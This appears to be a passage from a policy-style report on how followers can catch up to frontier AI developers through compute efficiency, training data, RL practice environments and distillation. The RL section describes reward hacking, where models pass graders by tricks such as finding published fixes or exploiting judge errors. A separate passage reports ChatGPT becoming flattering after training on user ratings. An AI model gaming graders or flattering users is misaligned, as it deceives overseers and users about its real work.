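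The true figure is higher, because Barnett could not count failed experiments or later tests at larger scale. If nine attempts failed for every one that succeeded, and each used the same amount of compute, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train about four models like R1. A large company could easily afford that, but a start-up could not. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Much of this presumably goes to failed attempts and to adapting known methods to the company's own models, so a company's private know-how probably took far more compute to develop than its published ideas.

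Some innovations need many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, most of them because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result. But the inventors of one technique for dividing a model between chips tested it on hardware with the capacity of about 480 H100s. A newcomer without access to a large cluster could not have run that test, however efficient its researchers were.

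Inventing new training methods is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If that continues, small developers will not be able to keep inventing at the frontier through cheaper chips alone, though they can still use what others publish. Barnett's list covers only pre-training in openly described models, so it leaves out methods like the one used to train o1.

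### Ten times less compute

Epoch AI's essay asks whether better methods can make up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose that a developer's effective compute is

E = a × C

where C is its actual compute and a is the efficiency of its methods. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute draws level only if its methods are ten times as efficient as the leader's. An improvement that both adopt raises both values of a by the same factor and leaves the gap where it was.

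Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute will invent faster than the leaders. Scarcity does push them to look for ways to use less compute, such as GRPO. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some innovations also help more as models get larger. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

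Copying also has limits. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader made further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need to do their own research despite being able to copy. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their work. Training on a stronger model's outputs may help more, but Epoch AI does not expect even that to close a tenfold gap.

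R1 is the best counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as R1, though it calls this figure speculative. The two models did about equally well in mathematics, but on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30 per cent and o1 scored 47. Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning could offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but points out that a company with plenty of compute made this one.

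Barnett's figures weaken the argument about invention. If eight chips were enough for the transformer, Google's success may have owed more to its researchers than to its computing power, and a poorer company that hired equally good people could do the same. Hiring them would still be difficult, because high pay and large clusters attract researchers.

I find Epoch AI's argument convincing for competition at the frontier, but it matters less for dangerous capabilities, because a follower may only need to reach a fixed level. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, never buys more, and learns every improvement at once, it reaches the leader's present level after

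ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If each improvement reaches the follower six months late, the total delay is 2.6 years. Secrecy accounts for half a year of that, and the shortage of chips for the rest. If the follower also doubles its compute every year, the delay falls to about 1.6 years.

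## Proprietary data

A developer that knows how to train a model still needs training data, and some of the best data belongs to companies that don't have to share it. Developers use four main kinds: text from the web and books, archives they license from publishers, examples they pay experts to write, and records of how people use a finished model. *The Weakest Link*, a comparison of American and Chinese AI by the policy group ARI, reports that pre-training takes trillions of tokens, while the later stages take millions of curated examples. A newcomer can therefore have plenty of one kind of data and too little of another.

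### Web text and books

Most pre-training text is free to anyone. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies web pages and gives them away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the text it gathered before 2023 at about 240 trillion tokens. Developers discard most of this text because much of it is repetitive or useless. DCLM, a widely used open collection, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or between 1 and 2 per cent.

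Larger open collections now exist. *AICC* (2025) describes one of 7.3 trillion tokens, whose builders used an AI model to extract text from web pages. In their test, 372 billion tokens remained after filtering, compared with 317 billion when they used another extraction method. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the 6-trillion-token mixture they trained on. Microsoft AI collected 30 trillion, so a newcomer relying on one of these collections has at most about a third as much text. It can partly compensate by repeating good documents, though returns diminish after about four passes.

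Olmo 3 is a good test of how well a model trained on open data can perform. The table compares its largest reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which was trained on about six times as many tokens.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4% | 88.8% |
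| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 57.5% | 67.3% |

The open model came out about eight months after Qwen 3. Training its slightly weaker first version took 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI points out that the saving in tokens comes partly from training on other models' outputs. Both models are also small and at least a year old, so the comparison does not show whether open data would be enough for frontier models.

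Other developers can use the collection without repeating the work. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes training three versions of a model on slight variations of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training mixture, then averaging their weights. The averaged model did better than any of the three.

### Filtering and mixing

The quality of a text collection depends mainly on what its makers select. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text, chosen either at random or with a filter, and found that the filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tests. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) matched the score of a model trained on DCLM with 34.4 per cent less compute. A developer with better-cleaned text can therefore reach the same score with about a third fewer chips.

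Choosing the proportions of each kind of text also matters. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens apiece. Each model had a different random mixture of sources, and there were about five times as many models as sources.
2. They tested every model and fitted equations that predicted its scores from its mixture.
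3. They searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat.

The chosen web mixture contained much more science and software text than the web does. It improved the average result of a billion-parameter model, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. Mixing 24 topics this way takes about 120 tiny models and 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern chip could do in a few days. The method is public and needs little enough compute for a newcomer to use it.

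The team also repeated the best documents instead of using every acceptable one once. In one example, it dropped the worst 40 per cent of the text on a topic and used the best 5 per cent seven times. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found a similar benefit for German, which has less text available, but repeating a less carefully chosen subset worked poorly.

With enough compute, filtering may stop being useful. Mohri and colleagues compared five filters with no filter on a sample of 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. After enough passes through the text, models with at least 330 million parameters did best without filtering, but a model with 15 million parameters probably never would. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. For the whole pool, the researchers project that unfiltered text would beat text from a standard filter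 at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pre-training runs, so a newcomer still has to filter well.

AI agents can do some of the work of preparing training data. In *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent found, cleaned and combined public data sets for post-training a small model. The resulting model scored 31.02 per cent on GPQA, against 30.35 per cent for the version its own maker had post-trained. The lead is tiny, and random guessing would score 25 per cent, but the agent needed no private data.

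### The closing of the web

Website owners increasingly refuse access to the crawlers that collect text for AI, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers they do not want. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a 2024 audit that found such restrictions on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites supplying the most text to three training collections, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. It also cites a finding that 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, while only 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites do, so the text that developers are losing is better than average.

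Common Crawl's free archive is losing text too. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 per cent of the sites it examined disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Some news sites disallowed every major AI crawler except the one run by a company that had paid for a licence.

Default settings may soon close much more of the web to AI training. Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026) reported that from 15 September, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertising. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) then announced a scheme with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site disallow training and stay visible in search. Website owners had feared losing search traffic if they disallowed training, so the scheme could weaken an advantage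 that companies with search engines have in collecting training data.

Developers that copied websites before the restrictions have only a limited advantage, because Common Crawl's old copies are still public. A newcomer can get much of the same older text and mainly lacks recent work from good sites. A robots.txt file is only a request, so a developer that ignores it can collect more than one that complies. This part of the barrier therefore holds back careful developers most and is less useful against careless ones.

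### Books and copyright

Books are harder to get legally in bulk, and using pirated copies has become expensive. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring them from pirate sites was not.

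A newcomer can therefore buy books and scan them. At an assumed $20 a copy, including scanning, 482,000 books would cost about $10 million. At 130,000 tokens each, they would supply about 63 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of Olmo 3's mixture. Books may be more useful per token than web pages because they are long and well edited, but access to them is unlikely to determine who can build a capable model.

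The settlement does favour early developers in one way. Anthropic paid after it had become rich, while a similar settlement could bankrupt a start-up today. The legal risk also depends on the country. ARI counted at least 47 copyright lawsuits over AI training data in the United States and about five in China, where the government can set such cases aside.

### Licensed archives

Publishers hold large archives of edited writing, and the best-known ones charge tens of millions of dollars a year to license them. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a five-year agreement between News Corp and OpenAI worth $250 million. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years and signed deals with seven other publishers in December 2025.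 Some licences result from lawsuits. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

Ten agreements at $50 million would cost $500 million a year. A start-up could not pay that, but a company that can afford a frontier training run probably could. Newcomers may soon have a cheaper option. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme in which payments depend on how much an AI product's answers use a publisher's content.

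There is little evidence that licensed news makes models more capable. Anthropic built some of the world's best models before it paid any news publisher. Its first agreement with one, the Associated Press in November 2026, let Claude show live election results. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) reports that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to force it to negotiate, and that a lack of current news had limited Claude's answers. Recent licensing deals have also moved away from training. Rob Kelly, who tracks them, told The Media Copilot that training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 per cent, whereas the vast majority included it in 2024.

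Companies that want their models to answer questions about the news have to keep paying for licences, but this is only a weak barrier to building a dangerous model. Private archives of scientific or industrial records might matter more, because the web contains no close substitute. Little is publicly known about what these archives cost or how they affect models.

### Examples written by experts

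Developers pay programmers, doctors, mathematicians and other specialists to write example answers or correct a model's mistakes. The developer usually keeps the results private, but other customers can hire the same suppliers. Two of the largest suppliers are Surge AI and Mercor. Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average.

At that rate, a worked answer that takes two hours costs $170. Ten thousand would cost $1.7 million, and a million would cost $170 million. The cost of a large collection is a serious obstacle for a small company, but not for one that can pay for a frontier training run.

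A small amount of such data can have a large effect. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write examples and rank answers. People preferred the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The experiment is old and measured how well a model followed instructions rather than how much it could do. A frontier model needs examples that are hard even for specialists, so people who can write them are hard to find.

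Newcomers can start from a stronger model's answers or from free examples, such as the post-training data that Ettinger and colleagues also published. Developers also pay experts to write tasks that come with graders instead of finished answers. Buying new data probably takes months rather than years if the newcomer knows what its model lacks. Suppliers may help the newcomer work this out sooner, because their staff have seen what other developers order.

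### Records of how people use a model

Only a company with a popular product has many records of what users ask, which answers they reject and which suggested code they keep. These records could help the company improve its model and attract more users, whose records would help it improve the model further.

The strength of the loop determines how much this matters. Suppose that 1 per cent more usage data improves a model enough to attract e per cent more users. A small initial lead then grows to

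final lead = initial lead / (1 − e)

A lead of 10 per cent grows to 12.5 per cent if e is 0.2 and to 50 per cent if e is 0.8. If e reaches 1, the lead keeps growing until something else stops it.

The best public evidence for the loop comes from a narrow product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was training its code-suggestion model on users' responses. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company could release an updated version within about two hours. Users accepted the new model's suggestions 28 per cent more often than its predecessor's, partly because it had learned to make fewer of them. The comparison does not show how much the model would have improved with a tenth of the users.

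User approval can also mislead a developer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company withdrew the updated model within days because it flattered people too much, and later said the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

For general capability, the history of the leading companies suggests that the feedback loop between user data and model quality is weak. ChatGPT has long had far more users than Claude, yet Anthropic's models have often matched or beaten OpenAI's. xAI reached the frontier without an established assistant, and Llama 4 disappointed despite Meta's billions of social-media users. However, Claude is especially popular with programmers, whose long working sessions may be more useful for training than casual conversations. The loop could therefore be stronger in software than these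 comparisons suggest.

Newcomers have poor substitutes for these records. Researchers collected WildChat, an open set of a million conversations, by offering people free access to ChatGPT, and a developer could give away a product in exchange for data. Neither option quickly produces millions of records of skilled people at work. Such records are probably the slowest of the four kinds of data to spread, though their value for building a dangerous model is the least certain.

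### Synthetic data from a developer's own models

A developer can make up for some missing data by having its own models write more. This helps most when the process adds something the model did not already produce reliably. For example, DeepSeek kept only its model's correct answers for further training, and the checking supplied new information. A model can also turn a badly written page into clear questions and answers. About 58 per cent of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture was synthetic, though some of that synthetic data came from other developers' models.

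Training a model on unchecked AI output can make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Each model slightly under-represented rare words and ideas, and the next learned from that narrower text, so errors accumulated. Keeping a tenth of the original human text greatly reduced the damage.

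*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, explains why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, let E be the first generation's error. After n generations,

- if each generation's data replace the last, the error is n × E;
- if developers keep all earlier data, the error is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E.

After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and at most 1.55E in the second, where it never exceeds about 1.65E however many generations follow. Real developers keep human text and filter what their models write, so they are closer to the second case.

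Synthetic data reduces a newcomer's need for private data, but a leader with a stronger model can usually make better examples. The newcomer also needs a reliable way to check its own examples, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for medical advice or scientific judgement.

### Data for a narrow harmful capability

A system with one dangerous skill may need far less data than a general model, but the data must be relevant to that skill. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over decades and made public. A newcomer could download these structures in a day, but producing them independently would have been prohibitively expensive.

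How hard it is to get the necessary data depends on what the system is meant to do. Someone building a tool for breaking into computers can use public code and published reports of security flaws. A tool for designing a more dangerous pathogen might need measurements of how particular changes affect infection, and general web text can't replace them. If nobody has made the measurements, or if governments restrict access to them, the developer needs a laboratory and people able to run the experiments. Cheaper chips help little with that work, but publishing a single data set could remove the obstacle for everyone.

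## Practice environments for reinforcement learning

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools. It has to learn which actions work, in addition to what people have written. Developers train agents in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces, programs or problem sets where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the result. Developers could take pre-training text from the web, but *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that they have to build most RL tasks from scratch. A newcomer therefore needs to buy, build or generate these tasks.

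### A code repository with a bug

Suppose a task starts from a copy of a calendar program from just before its developers fixed a bug with 29 February. The model gets a short bug report and can open files, edit them and run programs inside a container, a sealed-off computer system that starts afresh for each attempt. When the model finishes, the grader runs the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that passed before. The attempt scores 1 if all these tests pass and 0 if not.

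The model might attempt the task 64 times. GRPO or a similar rule then compares the scores and updates the model, but nobody marks which steps mattered. If the successful attempts tended to begin by running the program on a leap year, the model becomes more likely to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. It also picks up some irrelevant habits, which mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks.

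Developers can make such tasks in bulk from GitHub, as Microsoft AI did. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that started from 450,000 proposed code changes and used a language model to work out how to install each program. The project ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix and kept 21,336 tasks, about one in 21. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. A developer that needs more tasks can have a model plant bugs in working code.

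Office work has no comparable archive. Engineers first have to build a working imitation of software such as a spreadsheet program or a travel website and fill it with realistic data. Accountants, lawyers or other specialists then write the tasks and decide how to grade them. One imitation can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one task.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

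GRPO needs tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of solving the task | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

These figures fit what developers ask for. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI in early 2026. Several wanted the model to succeed on a task in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent.

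A newcomer with a weak model therefore cannot simply use the leader's hardest tasks. Surge AI, which sells environments, found that a model with 122 billion parameters earned any reward on only 16.8 per cent of its office tasks in four attempts, and a model with 35 billion on 2.4 per cent. With partial credit for each requirement met, the larger model's figure rose to 82.7 per cent. Partial credit makes hard tasks usable, but it rewards work that a customer would reject, and someone has to divide each task into sensible requirements.

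### How models exploit weak graders

RL reinforces whatever scores well, including cheating. Suppose one of the 64 attempts repairs the calendar and three pass the tests with a trick. All four score 1, so training reinforces the trick three times as often as the repair. Tricks are usually easier than the real work, so the imbalance tends to grow.

This is reward hacking, the same problem DeepSeek had with its preference scores. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of the repository that contained the fix. An engineer can block either route after noticing it, but one founder said that finding the weaknesses takes "many many iterations". Interviewees still considered resistance to reward hacking the most important test of an environment's quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous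 year.

Graders also reject correct work. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article about data suppliers, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks, and that 59 per cent of 138 tasks checked had substantial faults. The share in the whole set may be lower if the checkers chose tasks that models kept failing. But most training tasks get much less scrutiny than this set, which developers had studied closely for years.

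Quality control is the main bottleneck, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. Suppliers can find experts fairly easily, but struggle to manage them and to make sure the experts don't have a language model do the work. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes worse problems in China, where a 5-million-yuan order may pass through several subcontractors until the price per item is 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5 per cent of the data is careful work and the rest is padding. Large buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. A newcomer can run the same tests, but it needs researchers and spare compute to do so.

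### What environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviews are the best public source on prices. Their figure for simple websites comes from Kourabi and Patel's publication, SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to about $20,000, rarely |
| Replica of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack | about $300,000 |
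| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Prices in late 2026 seem to be in a similar range, though few are public. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work across several programs. These records may not include a grader, so the comparison is rough.

The market has grown quickly. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent of it came from developers of general models. The total includes all kinds of expert data, not just environments. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so cheaper chips will do little to lower its prices.

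Investors are also funding more supply. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports that the valuation of one supplier, AfterQuery, rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September. Among smaller firms, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*) and Plato raised $16 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The larger companies are buying some of their smaller rivals. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) covered one such purchase in July.

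### The cost of 5,000 tasks

A newcomer that buys 5,000 tasks at the usual prices will pay between $1 million and $10 million. It also has to pay for the compute to train on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, forecast that an attempt would soon take about 500,000 tokens. With 64 attempts at $15 per million tokens, each task costs

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

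per training run. They assumed that a developer would use each task five times, in experiments and final runs, which makes $2,400.

| 5,000 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tasks, shared with other buyers | $1m to $10m |
| Tasks, exclusive | $4m to $50m |
| Compute, one training run | $2.4m |
| Compute, five uses | $12m |

The compute figure is probably too high. Erdil and colleagues were arguing that developers should spend thousands of dollars per task to avoid wasting compute, and their company, Mechanize, sells elaborate environments. They also calculated the figure from the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which a developer running its own chips would not pay.

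With shared tasks, the total cost is $13 million to $22 million. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to between $2.2 million and $11.2 million, and the tasks' share of it rises from between 8 and 45 per cent to between 45 and 89 per cent. These costs would deter a small group, but not a company that can afford to pre-train a large model. A newcomer also has little reason to pay for exclusivity, which mainly keeps the tasks away from competitors.

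Matching the leading developers would cost far more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, a hundred times as many as in the example. That is still much less than OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which one projection put at about $19 billion for 2026.

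### Suppliers that serve several developers

The quickest way for a developer that is behind to get good environments is to buy them from the companies that supply the leaders. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu), and that the environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Kourabi and Patel give no documents or measurements to support this.

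Later reporting makes the sales more plausible. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, though that figure covers all kinds of labelled data and comes second-hand from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu gives a lower estimate of 1–2 billion yuan (roughly $150–300 million) for China's whole budget for advanced data, but it may be counting only purchases from Chinese suppliers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor intends to open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese customers.

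Followers that buy tasks may also get know-how. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that suppliers learn from years of repeat orders, as developers find weaknesses in their models and ask for tasks to fix them. Dagher wants the United States to ban sales to Chinese developers and so has reason to stress the value of what suppliers offer, but the claim that they learn this way is believable. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic was often a new supplier's first customer and sometimes gave it tips on building environments. Anthropic's contracts may keep a particular environment exclusive, but the supplier's staff still know how to build new ones for other customers.

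Suppliers' own results suggest that buying a modest number of practice tasks can improve a model's performance. Mercor (2026) trained an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters on 1,928 ready-made tasks, which would cost roughly $0.4 million to $3.9 million at the usual prices. The model's score on 480 separate tasks in banking, consulting and law rose from 16.1 to 27.3 per cent. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) had earlier nearly doubled another open model's score on the same test with fewer than 1,000 examples. Mercor wrote both the practice tasks and the test, so the gains may be smaller on work that is less similar to the tasks.

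### Open and generated environments

A newcomer can get some environments free. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a public Environments Hub and pays people to add to it. The tasks it offers to pay for include AI research problems and textbook questions. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* offers 258,000 recorded attempts at 51,000 coding tasks, and about 60 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Buying 51,000 tasks at $200 each would cost over $10 million. A developer can train a model on the successful recordings without running the environments, but this trains it to copy the model that made the recordings.

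Models can also write environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones of four kinds. A small Llama model trained on the artificial problems did better at mathematics, which neither set covered, and at programming when it had ten tries at each problem. The variety of the artificial problems apparently made up for their smaller number.

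*EnvFactory* (2026) used only 85 generated environments and 2,575 tasks, but on a test of using software tools over several turns, it beat methods that used far more. Adding environments helped at each of three model sizes. The gain was smaller from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75, but that step also added fewer environments. Other developers generate many more. FriendliAI hosts a model trained on 38,670 tasks in 3,865 artificial environments.

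Alibaba's Qwen researchers used a language model to simulate software by predicting what a program would return after each action. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training in 4,000 such simulations raised a 35-billion-parameter model's scores on two agent tests from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. The simulator was a large model specially trained for this task. When a general-purpose Qwen model ran the simulations instead, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second did not rise. A newcomer without a good simulator would therefore have gained little from this method.

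### Longer tasks and work that is hard to grade

Leading developers have to keep replacing their environments as their models master them, and the new tasks take longer attempts. Erdil and colleagues estimated that an attempt at a SWE-bench task took about 20,000 tokens, while an attempt at a frontier training task in August 2025 took about 100,000. Newer environments also combine several programs. For example, a simulated colleague might send a message halfway through a coding task to ask for a change.

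Building such environments takes a lot of expert labour. Dagher describes one set of tests for which Mercor had 256 professionals each spend five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files. If they worked eight-hour days at $85 an hour, the average rate Mercor said it paid, their time alone would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.7 million. Former bankers and corporate lawyers probably charge more than that average.

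Grading gets harder as tasks become more realistic. Tests can show that a program works, but not that another engineer could maintain it. Developers increasingly ask experts to write a list of criteria and have a model judge the work against it, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Some outcomes also take too long to observe. A simulation can check within seconds whether an agent filed an expense report, but it would take months to see whether the agent's business strategy worked.

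Leading developers are also building more of their own environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing", which saves the supplier's margin and hides the developer's priorities. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for expert data. Google owns the office programs that other developers have to imitate, and it can see how people use them. Followers can't buy these in-house environments, but they can build their own versions once they can see from the leader's product which skills are worth training.

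Tasks that leading developers have outgrown are more useful to a follower than the latest ones, because they are likely to suit a weaker model better and a supplier may be free to resell them. The supply of tasks suited to a given capability level should therefore grow each year, even while the price of frontier tasks rises.

### Whether skills carry over

The number of environments a follower needs depends on how much a skill learned in one improves performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models separately in each of five environments: a web shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world. The models gained 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in. Their average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

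Training in one environment sometimes made skills in another worse. The larger model's score in the web shop fell from 29 to 10 per cent after training in the grid world. Skills carried over well within a single environment. Practice on only the easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on the hard ones by 60 points. Training in several environments together gave better results overall. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that agents need worlds with different rules, because more tasks in the same few worlds do not prepare them for new worlds.

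There is some evidence that larger models generalise better. Surge AI trained a 122-billion-parameter model on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research, and its scores on software-engineering tests improved even though none of the tasks required coding. Xi and colleagues' two models each had 7 billion parameters or fewer. But Surge's result may also reflect its tasks, which were longer and more varied than a grid world. Surge also profits if customers believe that its environments teach general skills.

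The cost depends heavily on how much practice in one kind of work carries over to others. Suppose a follower wants an agent competent in 200 kinds of office work, each requiring a $300,000 replica and 250 tasks at $1,000 each. It would pay $110 million if nothing carried over, or $27.5 million if practice in one kind of work were enough for four. A company that can afford a frontier run could afford either sum. Contracts with experts typically run for a quarter or more, so a well-funded follower would probably need months rather than years.

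Training a model in a single dangerous skill takes far fewer environments than training a broadly capable one, and it hardly matters whether the skill carries over to other tasks. Hacking is comparatively easy to practise because software can check whether an attack worked, whereas a simulation cannot reliably show whether a redesigned pathogen would spread. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have harmful uses, but found no proof that the reported sales to Chinese developers included such environments.

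## Training on the outputs of a stronger model

A follower that doesn't have enough expert examples, practice tasks or training know-how can get some of each from a model that already has the skills it wants. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026 American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission on a very large scale.

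### How distillation works

A developer that can only send requests to the teacher usually works in this order:

1. Staff collect prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, that cover the skills the student lacks.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, often several for each prompt.
3. They discard the bad answers by checking the final result, running tests or having a model judge them.
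4. They fine-tune the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, much as in pre-training.
5. They usually continue with RL on the student's own attempts.

How much the student learns depends on which outputs the developer can collect. Final answers show what a good result looks like but not how to reach one, so they help little with hard problems. Written reasoning is more useful because it shows the teacher choosing an approach, checking its work and going back after a mistake. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that the data would be very hard to train on without this reasoning.

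The teacher's probabilities contain more information still. At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant training on all of these numbers. The developer adjusts the student to reduce

D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives "infection" a probability of 70 per cent, "influenza" 20 and "inflammation" 10. A saved answer contains only one of these words, whereas the probabilities show all three. With enough saved answers the student would see the words in the right proportions anyway, so the probabilities mainly reduce the amount of data it needs. Companies that sell access to a model rarely supply the full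 set, so outsiders mostly have to work with text.

Developers that own both models can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and the teacher's probabilities show how good each token was. An attempt of 5,000 tokens gives 5,000 corrections, whereas ordinary RL might give it a single score. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a Korean model, describes using several teachers this way to combine twelve specialist models into one.

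### What the follower saves

Distillation is a cheap substitute for expert data. At $15 per million tokens, a 10,000-token answer from the teacher costs 15 cents, so a million answers would cost $150,000, compared with about $170 million from specialists. The specialists' answers may be better, especially where the teacher is weak, but a follower could discard most of the teacher's answers and still pay far less.

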